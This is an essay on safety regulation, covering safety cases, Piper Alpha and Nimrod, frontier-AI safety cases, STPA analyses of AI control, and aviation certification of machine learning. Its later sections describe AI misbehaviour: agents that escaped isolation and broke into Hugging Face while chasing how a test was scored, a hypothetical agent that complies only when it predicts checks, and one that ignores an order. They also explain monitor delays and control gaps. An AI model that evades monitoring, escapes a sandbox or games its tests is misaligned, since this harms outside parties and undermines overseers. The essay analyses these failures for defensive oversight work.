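Elsewhere the FAA is extending delegation. In late 2025 it allowed authorised companies to take on some pilot certification, and it plans to rely less on individual delegates. The agency's reason, quoted in NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), is that managing organisations is "more efficient" than managing many individuals. Congress is also considering a bill that would have the FAA issue guidance on delegation for electric air taxis and similar aircraft (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026). These designs are new, so the FAA will have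 less experience to draw on when deciding which findings it can safely leave to the manufacturer.

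## Should regulators prescribe rules or judge safety cases?

Prescriptive rules specify the design features or procedures a company must use, such as a relief valve of a certain size on every pressurised tank. Goal-based rules specify a result, such as that nobody gets hurt if the pressure rises too high, and let the company choose how to achieve it and justify that choice. Regulators have few past accidents on which to base detailed rules for new designs such as electric air taxis, but they can instead set a goal and ask the manufacturer to show that the design meets it.

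An inspector can check in minutes whether a valve is the size a rule requires, but needs much longer to check a company's reasons for fitting a different valve, or none. However, a prescriptive rule covers only the dangers its drafters foresaw, and companies can dispute whether it applies to them. After the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, US officials wanted BP to bring its existing relief valves up to an industry standard. BP's lawyers replied that the standard was only "a recommended practice" and that most American refineries did not meet it either, according to *Explaining “Safety Case”* (Hopkins, 2012).

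Hopkins, an emeritus professor at the Australian National University, prefers the general duty in British and Australian law to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. A company must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If the precaution costs C and reduces the expected harm by B, the company must take it whenever

C ≤ kB

where k is greater than 1, though the law doesn't say by how much. B is hard to calculate too, because it requires a price for human life. Economists' estimates of that price depend on how rich a country is, so Hopkins objects that a pipeline company could use them to justify spending far less on safety in Nigeria than in Japan. Britain's regulator favoured such calculations at first but came to rely more on good industry practice. In other words, the goal led back to something like a set of rules.

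Most regulators in fact use both approaches. American aviation combines a detailed software standard, DO-178C, with the goal that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable".

### A small safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts: the scope, the objective (the main claim), the argument and the evidence. Suppose an oil company wants to show that the living quarters on a platform are safe from a gas fire:

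| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | Normal operation, with the gas detectors switched on |
| Claim | A gas leak at the compressor will not kill anyone in the living quarters |
| Argument | Valves cut off the gas, and what remains burns out before the fire can get through the wall |
| Evidence | Tests in which the valves closed within 30 seconds; a calculation that the remaining gas would burn for at most 20 minutes; a furnace test in which the wall held for 60 minutes |

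The claim could be false even if all this evidence is accurate. The argument covers a fire but not an explosion, which might destroy the wall at once. The case also omits maintenance, when workers may switch the detectors off. A reviewer who checked only the test certificates would miss both problems.

### Piper Alpha

In 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea restarted a pump after maintenance, and high-pressure hydrocarbons leaked from it. The explosions and fire killed 167 people. In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp describe the rules of the time as prescriptive and partly derived from a 1930s onshore regime. Companies only had to comply with the rules, so they had little reason to look for the particular dangers of each platform.

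Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in 1990. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive, and in 1992 it began requiring every installation to have a safety case in order to operate. The operator had to identify the major hazards and show that it was controlling them and reducing the risks as far as reasonably practicable. At first, it also had to resubmit the case every three years.

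Safety cases put the main responsibility for safety on the companies, where Leveson usually wants it. Yet she became the best-known critic of safety cases, largely because of what can go wrong when nobody checks them properly.

### Nimrod

In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan. Its safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers, and Charles Haddon-Cave's official review called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict that it was essentially a "paperwork" exercise, and his reminder that safety cases are about "managing risk, not assuming safety". The review also blamed a "culture of paper safety". *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* quotes this phrase to describe organisations where employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe.

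Hopkins draws a different lesson from the crash. In his view, the Nimrod safety case lacked the scrutiny that makes a safety case worth having. The Air Force approved it internally, at a "customer acceptance conference", and no outside regulator ever challenged it. He thinks a safety case regime needs five things: a systematic way of managing hazards, participation by the workforce, a duty to make the case to a regulator, a general legal duty to reduce risk, and a competent, independent regulator with enough resources.

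That is probably true, but if every bad safety case counts as a misuse of the method, no accident could ever be evidence against it. A government needs to know how often companies and regulators will use the method well.

### The problem of bias

Leveson advised the presidential commission on the Macondo oil well blowout, but disagreed with its recommendation to adopt an approach similar to the North Sea's. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) examined the idea. Leveson (2014) summarised her objections on a mailing list for safety engineers, in a thread about the New York Times article *The Next Accident Awaits*.

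Leveson starts with confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to argue that a platform is safe will look for reasons why it is. In hazard analysis, engineers look for ways the platform could kill someone. She adds that reviewers share the writers' bias, so a reviewer may simply agree with the writer.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore regime as a regulator after Piper Alpha, accepts in his review of *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that bias is a problem. He says it is why British and Australian regulators put so much emphasis on challenging each case rigorously. These challenges help only if reviewers set out to find what is wrong. A regulator could make this more likely by asking one reviewer to argue that the installation is unsafe.

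Rules don't remove the bias either. Tracy White, another contributor to the mailing list, complained that people accustomed to prescriptive regulation tend to argue that a system is safe because they did x, y and z, without explaining why those steps were enough. Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS had a similar weakness, since it met the required figure only with an untested assumption about pilots.

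### Who would check the cases?

If companies can choose their own arguments, regulators must be able to judge any argument a company might make. Leveson doubts that enough people can do this, and says she doesn't know many who could do it well, herself included. A European regulator once told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand in detail, so they accepted probabilistic arguments that the systems would meet their targets. He had no answer when she asked how regulators could know whether the probabilities were reasonable if they did not understand the designs.

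She also doubts that governments would pay for the staff. In 2014 she reported that Norway had about 100 people on compliance and audit work for 105 offshore installations, each with at least a master's degree or equivalent training. The United States had about 60 offshore inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. To match Norway's ratio it would have needed

3,500 × 100/105 ≈ 3,300 inspectors

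These comparisons are rough because a small unmanned platform needs less attention than a large one, but size alone cannot explain a gap this wide.

Hopkins agrees with much of this. He writes that regulators in such a regime must be able to talk to company risk managers as equals, which means paying them much more than inspectors usually earn. He also worried about the attitude of James Watson, then head of the US offshore regulator, who said of a new safety management rule, "We will do very few audits ourselves." Hopkins and Leveson disagree mostly about politics. Hopkins wants the United States to build a regulator good enough to judge safety cases, while Leveson expects the country would adopt safety cases without building such a regulator.

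She has some reason to be suspicious, because in her experience some of the American companies promoting safety cases wanted to escape rigorous procedures and save money. Wilkinson replies that the British regime was neither cheap nor easy for companies. He cites a 2003 study by the consultants Vectra in which some companies questioned whether safety cases were worth the cost, with one or two suggestions that the expense could make an operation uneconomic. Both accounts could be accurate, because the cost of a safety case depends on whether a demanding regulator reads it.

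Prescriptive regulation needs fewer staff, according to Leveson, but its regulators can still run short of expertise, as the FAA did when it had 45 people to oversee Boeing. Detailed rules are also harder to write for a varied industry. Leveson's favourite example of safety without safety cases is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, but Wilkinson points out that the Navy runs a small number of similar submarine classes. Offshore installations, by contrast, range from drilling rigs to floating production vessels, many of them unique, and belong to many companies.

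### Did offshore safety improve?

Leveson's last objection is that advocates have not shown that safety cases work better than the alternatives. She notes that civil aviation has one of the best safety records and relies on prescriptive regulation. In her 2011 paper she had gone further, writing that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source for this and that published North Sea data do not support it.

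The aviation comparison is also weak. Elsewhere in the same thread, Leveson argues that safety cases cannot be credited with Britain's good record on workplace safety, because that record began at least a century before they did. By the same reasoning, aviation's record may owe more to its investigators or its slow-changing designs than to its style of regulation.

Defenders of safety cases concede that they lack proof that the method works. Hopkins quotes a 2006 report for Britain's regulator that found "no direct evidence" that the onshore safety case rules were reducing the risk of major accidents. The report added that such evidence was not expected because major accidents are so rare. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, call the evidence for the method's value poor. They add that most other safety activities have the same problem, so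 it is more useful to ask whether and where safety cases do better than the alternatives.

Acheampong and colleagues tried to get around the rarity of disasters by studying leaks of oil and gas, which are much more common and can start a disaster, as on Piper Alpha. Their model of British offshore leaks from 1995 to 2011 is, in simplified form,

log(expected leaks) = a + b × year + effects of age, type, location and depth + log(number of installations)

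The last term turns the count into a rate per installation. They estimate that e^b is 0.968, which means 3.2 per cent fewer leaks each year. Over the 16 years from 1995 to 2011 that amounts to

0.968¹⁶ ≈ 0.59

or a fall of about 41 per cent. (The paper elsewhere gives a total reduction of 21 per cent, but this appears to come from reading −0.209, a change in the number of leaks per year, as a percentage.)

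The study can't show that safety cases caused the fall in leaks. Its data start three years after the regulations, so it can't compare leak rates before and after. It also doesn't include a country that did not require safety cases, where better equipment might have reduced leaks just as much. When the researchers add the oil price to the model, the estimated decline shrinks to 0.8 per cent a year and is no longer statistically significant. They also had no data on what companies spent on maintenance or how regulators targeted inspections.

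The timing also raises doubt about whether the original regulations reduced leaks. When the model estimates each year separately, the leak rate stays within about 8 per cent of its 1995 level until 2004, then falls to roughly 60 per cent of that level by 2008. The fall therefore began more than ten years after the original regulations, though around the time Britain revised them in 2005. The 2011 estimate is nearly five times the 1995 level, so far out of line with earlier years that it may reflect a problem in the data.

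The evidence on how safety cases might help is somewhat better. The Vectra study found good support for the view that they improved how organisations identified and controlled hazards. Some organisations had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before writing one. This benefit comes from doing the analysis, so a company that pays a consultant to produce the document may not get it.

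Lord Cullen recommended using both rules and safety cases, and that still seems right. If engineers already know that a certain valve prevents explosions, a regulator should require it so that nobody has to argue for it. Safety cases are more useful for the parts of a design that no rule yet covers, provided the regulator has people who can find flaws in the safety case.

### Safety cases for AI

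AI is an obvious candidate for goal-based regulation, because a rule about how to test this year's models may be useless for next year's. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) write a safety case before major decisions such as a release. Several companies had already published safety frameworks, company-wide policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A safety case would apply to one system, and developers would also have to explain in it why staying below the thresholds keeps people safe.

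The proposal includes a sketch of a safety case for a model available to anyone with a free online account. The main claim is that the chance of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. Experts decide which capabilities would be dangerous, and test results, along with reports from outsiders who try to misuse the model, show that it lacks them. The case allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt and equip the model, after which the developer must write a new case.

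Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound. The figure of one in ten million is the weakest part. By the same rule that applies to aircraft software, confirming it with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million years without such an event. The figure therefore has to come from the argument, and "our tests found no dangerous capability" is a much weaker claim than "the chance is below one in ten million".

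Safety cases are also difficult to scope. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". An oil platform has one location and a known crew. The context is much harder to describe for a general-purpose model, which may have millions of users who can ask it for almost anything.

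The argument from inability also fails once a model becomes capable enough. The developer must then show that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause harm. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably.

OpenAI has since adopted the idea. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and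 again before release.

Some of the supporting claims are easy to check. For instance, OpenAI says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and an inspector with access could time it. Judging whether 35 seconds is fast enough is much harder, because it depends on what the model could do in that time. If only people who work for OpenAI review the answer, the arrangement will have the same weakness as the Nimrod's.

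### An outside reading of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured much like a safety case. The part on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, makes eight main claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support this one, covering earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models and the results of tests on them. None of the four puts the danger lower than "unlikely".

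Several moderately good reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they do not share a weakness. Two valves serviced by the same careless contractor, for example, may both fail for the same reason. Anthropic lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, which could undermine more than one kind of evidence at once.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling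 out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, Anthropic's case depends mainly on the models being unable to cause a catastrophe, and it will get weaker as the models improve.

The review shows that an outside reader can find serious gaps in such an argument. But the reviewers did not independently check the evidence. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests for the review. The internal version contained examples that the public one left out, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

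METR had much more access for its next assessment, in November, which covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The greater access also brought more secrecy. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could list much of what was missing, but the public has to rely on METR's account of what the evidence showed.

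Leveson predicted this difficulty for aircraft, where a safety case could not be open to independent evaluation because most design details are proprietary. Aviation regulators deal with this by inspecting the confidential designs themselves, and can refuse a certificate if they are not satisfied. METR can publish its doubts about Anthropic's safety case but cannot reject it.

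## What does a control analysis of AI deployment show?

METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models could not yet do enough harm. As models become more capable, safety depends more on which computers a company lets them use, who watches them and who can stop them. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) argues that engineers cannot make an AI system safe through the model alone, and must also consider its users, the people it affects, and the organisations and laws around it. Dobbe makes the argument again in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the International AI Safety Report, which is a scientific review of the risks of general-purpose AI.

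### Leveson's lessons applied to AI

Dobbe applies seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* to AI. Some carry over almost unchanged, such as the lessons that reliable software can be unsafe and that blame gets in the way of learning. He adds more when he discusses particular cases.

Some police forces use a model to predict where crimes will occur. Its developers can test the predictions for bias and correct them. But if officers make more arrests in certain neighbourhoods, those arrests become data for the next version of the model, which may then send officers back to the same streets. This feedback loop includes the police as well as the software, so correcting the model alone cannot break it. Dobbe proposes including police practice in the hazard analysis from the start.

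Dobbe applies the four conditions for control (goal, action, model and observability) to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly because of automated risk scores. The scores influenced real decisions, so the system met the action condition. But it relied on information it should not have used, its designers had not modelled what a false accusation does to a family, and no safeguard limited the harm. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. He argues that if the designers had considered these effects, they would have seen the need for a constraint against unjustified accusations and a proper way to contest them.

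His lesson about operator error matters for today's AI because companies and lawmakers often rely on a person to supervise the machine. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver was looking at her phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about people's tendency to stop watching automation that usually works. A company should expect its main safeguard to fail if that safeguard is a person who must stay alert all day while almost nothing happens.

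These cases are good evidence that work on the model is not enough. They can't show how much of the danger lies outside the model, because Dobbe chose them to illustrate his lessons. The software in each case also did one fairly narrow job, whereas many AI systems now work as agents, which carry out long tasks by writing and running their own programs.

### Where the loop can break

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways people could lose control of an AI system by the part of the feedback loop that breaks down. In the paper's basic loop, people are the controller and the AI is part of the process they control. The paper's example is an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag any plans for a bombing. Staff check samples of the agent's work and update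 it when necessary.

| Part of the loop | Its role here | How control could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm | How staff decide what to do | Staff depend on the agent so much that they keep using it despite its mistakes |
| Process model | What staff believe about the agent | Suspects adopt new code words, but staff still believe the agent catches most threats |
| Actuator | How a decision takes effect | Testing and approval delay an update, and a threat goes unnoticed in the meantime |
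| Controlled process | What the agent does | Developers trained the agent to value privacy, so it does not flag chats when that would identify someone |
| Sensor | How staff learn what the agent does | The agent predicts which chats staff will check and follows its instructions only in those |

The first three failures could easily happen with ordinary software. The last is specific to an AI that can influence its overseers and work out when they will check it.

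Forcing the agent to obey is not always safe either. In one scenario, staff order the agent to flag every chat containing a certain word. The agent predicts that this would overwhelm the officers with false alarms and ignores the order. If staff notice only the disobedience and correct it, they increase the risk of missing a real threat.

Barrett and colleagues offer the classification as a set of prompts for analysts and do not claim that it is complete. They tried it on an invented case and did not compare it with other methods. They also left out the managers and regulators above the staff, AI systems that modify themselves, and groups of agents that affect each other. They say it is an open question whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than people. An analyst might find that no effective control structure is possible, which would be a reason not to build the system.

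Mylius had already applied STPA to an AI coding agent in 2025. According to Barrett and colleagues, Mylius found that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

### A company reconstructed from public documents

Carlucci and colleagues cover much more of the organisation. They model a generic AI developer whose staff use a coding agent on the company's own software. AI companies don't publish a plan of who controls what, so the researchers assembled one from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company documents, and laws in California and the European Union. Their model has 15 controllers, ranging from a sandbox (an isolated environment in which an agent can run programs) to an executive responsible for safety. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time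 to prevent serious harm.

The analysis applied three methods to this imaginary company. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks a written plan for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback. STPA looks for unsafe control actions, and FRAM examines how ordinary work could become dangerous.

STECA produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The companies describe their monitoring and code review in some detail, but are much vaguer about who is in charge. Four control actions had no named controller:

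- maintaining the rules on which sensitive systems the agent may use
- assessing the risk of a catastrophe from internal use, and summarising it every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model, or switching to a weaker one, if confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California law requires the assessments, summaries and incident reports, so it is odd that an outsider can't find out who is responsible for them.

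The tools that enforce the rules have a similar gap. The documents describe the sandbox, the access controls and the list of commands the agent may run, but not who decides what these should allow. Code reviewers check one change at a time. If staff grant the agent a small exception every week, nobody has the job of checking their combined effect after a year.

Carlucci and colleagues also found an imbalance in the power to deploy a model. The documents name an executive who can let staff start using a model before its audit is complete, but nobody with the matching power to narrow its use. However, according to the researchers' own table of controls, the same executive can restrict deployment when deciding how far to scale up. The remaining gap is that nobody has the job of pulling back a model already in use when doubts arise. That is arguably the more important power, since staff will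 by then depend on the model.

The researchers used FRAM to look for safeguards that might weaken together. The same managers and safety staff set the rules for the programmers, the agent, the code reviewers and the monitors. If they relax those rules to get work done faster, every safeguard weakens at once, as happened at Bhopal. Switching to a new model can suddenly have the same effect if the monitors were tuned to the old one. Even a careful reviewer may be misled by the agent's explanation of its own code, and may check that the code matches the explanation without asking whether the change is a good idea.

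The study's most important limit, which the paper stresses, is that a gap in public documents need not be a gap in practice. A company may have someone who can pause a model at any hour but not say so publicly. FRAM normally requires observing people at work, which the researchers did not do. It also assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the safeguards. For the STPA part, the researchers used a language model to draft about 250 loss scenarios, which they checked, and to group them into about 30 types. They did not rank the dangers. The results are best treated as questions to put to a real company.

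### The cost of a late alert

One of the unsafe control actions in the STPA analysis is that the safety staff stop an agent too late, after it has already produced something harmful. The warning may have been slow to reach them, or the company may have taken too long to decide. Either way, the damage depends on how much the agent can do in the meantime:

actions before a response = delay ÷ time per action

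The public documents suggest a delay of about 30 minutes before a person reviews a suspicious case. Suppose the agent acts once every ten seconds. Then

(30 × 60) ÷ 10 = 180

so it takes 180 actions before the first alert reaches anyone. The ten seconds is only an assumption, but even an agent that acted once a minute would take 30 actions.

The real delay can be longer, because the 30 minutes are counted from the end of an interaction and agents sometimes work on one task for hours or even a day. If the monitor reads a session only after it ends, an agent that works for two hours takes 720 actions before the monitor starts.

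From this, Carlucci and colleagues derive the constraint that the company must be able to detect and stop any action that matters to safety faster than the agent can carry it out. If it can't, it must slow the agent or hold its output until the checks catch up. Slowing every action to the speed of human review would make the agent nearly useless, so the company has to decide which actions can wait. It might let an agent edit a draft freely but hold any change to access controls until someone approves it.

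### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other. They got around both restrictions and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. They obtained some private data and code from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

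For a CAST analysis, the hazard is that agents under test can affect computers outside the test. Two constraints follow. The agents must stay isolated, and if they do not, someone must notice and stop the test before they cause harm. OpenAI had put real effort into isolation, and the agents defeated it partly by exploiting software flaws that nobody had known about. These flaws were defects in components, so this was another accident with mixed causes. But OpenAI also describes, in its technical report on the incident, several occasions on which its staff could have stopped the tests:

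| Date (2026) | What staff could observe | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No effective response |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
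| 17 July | Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion the day before | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert reported unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and, the next day, connected them to the intrusion |

The on-call staff in June had accurate feedback, so a CAST investigator would ask why their advice made sense to them. One guess is that they were not alarmed because the whole purpose of the test was to have models attack software. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of the company's employees' reasoning, and nobody can complete a CAST analysis without it.

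The leaders who handled the July outage knew less than their own staff. OpenAI says they were unaware of the message board and of the significance of the agents' communication. Yet a team had seen an agent using a message board in May, and responders had identified a message board eight days before the outage investigation. At Walkerton, too, the people who detected the danger and the people who could remove it did not share what they knew.

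Given that process model, staff naturally treated the outage as damage to one service. They blocked the weakness they had found, withdrew the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the message board. Testing resumed, and by the next day the agents had a new board and a new way to reach the internet. This illustrates Rasmussen's view that removing one trigger usually just postpones the accident.

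The conditions of the test also encouraged the agents to misbehave. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods. Earlier training had sometimes rewarded them for probing the systems around a task. Dobbe's lesson that operators' surroundings produce their errors seems to apply to software agents as well.

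OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on many training runs and most internal coding work but not on these tests, which left a source of feedback unused. For the tests, it had also switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure the most that the models could do. That aim is reasonable, but switching off safeguards removes protection just when the models are attempting attacks, so the remaining controls should have been stricter than usual.

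OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably too favourable, because the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. A page would also have helped only if someone had then stopped the test, and in June the staff who responded to an alert did not.

### Who investigated, and what they could examine

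Outside bodies with an interest in the incident learned about it late. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. OpenAI first contacted the company about it as a worried customer, three days before it realized its own agents were involved. CyberScoop reports that fifteen state attorneys general wrote to ask for more details and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the intrusion, because OpenAI used it only internally.

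OpenAI (2026) says its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. A CAST investigator would also ask what that committee knew in May and June.

Wijk and colleagues, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and read messages and transcripts that the company supplied. They think OpenAI's openness set a good precedent. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning in May, and it could redact non-public information. The scope of their review also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The best independent evidence is therefore about the agents, while almost everything known about decisions by managers and on-call staff comes from OpenAI.

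METR has since called for independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR wants, including the models, complete transcripts and interviews with staff. The interviews matter most for CAST. Transcripts can show what an agent did and when, but only the people on call can explain why they let the test continue.

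### What OpenAI changed

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model that had driven the attack. It also paused some of its other training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). This pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. These decisions delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, so they are better evidence of a change in priorities than a new policy document would be.

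Several of the permanent changes correspond to gaps in the control structure. OpenAI now requires its reasoning monitors on all reinforcement learning training and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, can use tools. It says it is writing clearer rules on when staff must pass on a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The power to pause a model was one of the four control actions for which Carlucci and colleagues could find no named controller, though they could not tell whether that was a gap in practice. The need for clearer rules suggests that it was partly a gap in practice at OpenAI.

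The most useful change may be the rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes stopping the default when staff are unsure, whereas in June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

Thirty minutes is still a long time for a large group of agents. If 700 agents each act every ten seconds, they take

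700 × 180 = 126,000

actions before the deadline. Once someone orders a halt, the 35-second stop that OpenAI introduced later would allow each agent only three or four more. Most of the delay now comes from deciding whether to give the order. OpenAI's eventual aim is to have severe cases shut down automatically, which would remove that delay but make false alarms more costly. Carlucci and colleagues list stopping a normally working agent as an unsafe control action too, partly because staff who have seen several needless shutdowns may be slower to act on the next warning.

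OpenAI is also training its models to report a broken task or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. Researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). This fits the other half of Dobbe's argument, that a company can't rely solely on either the model or the controls around it.

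Within weeks, the isolation failed again under the new arrangements. A research model gained limited access to the internet, and this time OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its frontier training now runs without a live internet connection.

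## Can AI be certified as aircraft are?

To certify an AI system, a regulator would have to find that it meets the safety requirements for its use. This is realistic for a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image, because it has one task and engineers can describe the conditions it will operate in. A general-purpose model has no fixed task or operating conditions, so it is unclear what a certificate would cover.

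### A learned part with one job

Developers of conventional aviation software trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, but they can't do this with a machine-learned component. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's study for Britain's nuclear regulator, explains that engineers usually turn to machine learning because they cannot write down the right output for every input. The written requirement is as general as "find the runway", and the training examples become the real specification. If the network makes a mistake, developers have no faulty line of code to correct. They have to retrain the network, which can change how it handles unrelated images.

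In *Technical Discipline*, a page about its work on machine learning, the FAA accepts that traditional design assurance will not be enough for systems that use it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a replacement called learning assurance. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the developer must define the conditions in which the learned part has to work. For a runway detector, these might include distance, approach angle, light and weather. The developer then has to show that the training data represent all those conditions, estimate how well the network will handle images it has never seen, and decide what should happen when conditions fall outside those defined. If the data include few landings in rain at dusk, the developer must collect more examples or exclude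 such landings from the system's permitted use.

EASA sets these objectives without saying how to meet them. Werner and colleagues applied their own method to a collision avoidance system and defined more detailed conditions than other researchers had for the same task. Two competent developers could therefore submit quite different evidence for similar products.

EASA's rules for AI in aviation are unfinished. EASA (2026) distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that acts under their oversight (Level 2) and AI that operates with little or no human intervention (Level 3). In November 2025 it proposed rules for the first two levels. They cover networks that learn from a fixed set of examples but not yet reinforcement learning or generative AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that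 public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA has also published draft guidance on reinforcement learning and Level 3.

Manufacturers will need an agreed way to comply, like the one DO-178C provides for ordinary software. A joint committee on AI, formed in 2019 by the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International, is writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the standard as a draft. A supplement on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

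The US FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles for developing assurance methods. Airways reports that the FAA wants to introduce AI gradually and to treat systems that stay fixed after training differently from those that keep learning in service. According to Unmanned Airspace, the FAA also planned to ask manufacturers to disclose any use of AI early, and it planned to take part directly in AI projects because they are so new. Direct involvement would avoid one of the mistakes made with the 737 MAX, when the FAA delegated the review of a new function it did not understand. But *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a 2026 US research report, still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

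Adelard's study, which is non-binding advice to the nuclear regulator, suggests starting with uses that have no safety role. For more dangerous uses, an operator could argue that the rest of the system can tolerate any output from the AI, that other components will prevent harm, or that the AI removes greater risks than it creates. The first argument isn't sufficient by itself, because it would equally justify using a random number generator confined to the same safe range. The operator must also show that the AI is better than a simpler alternative.

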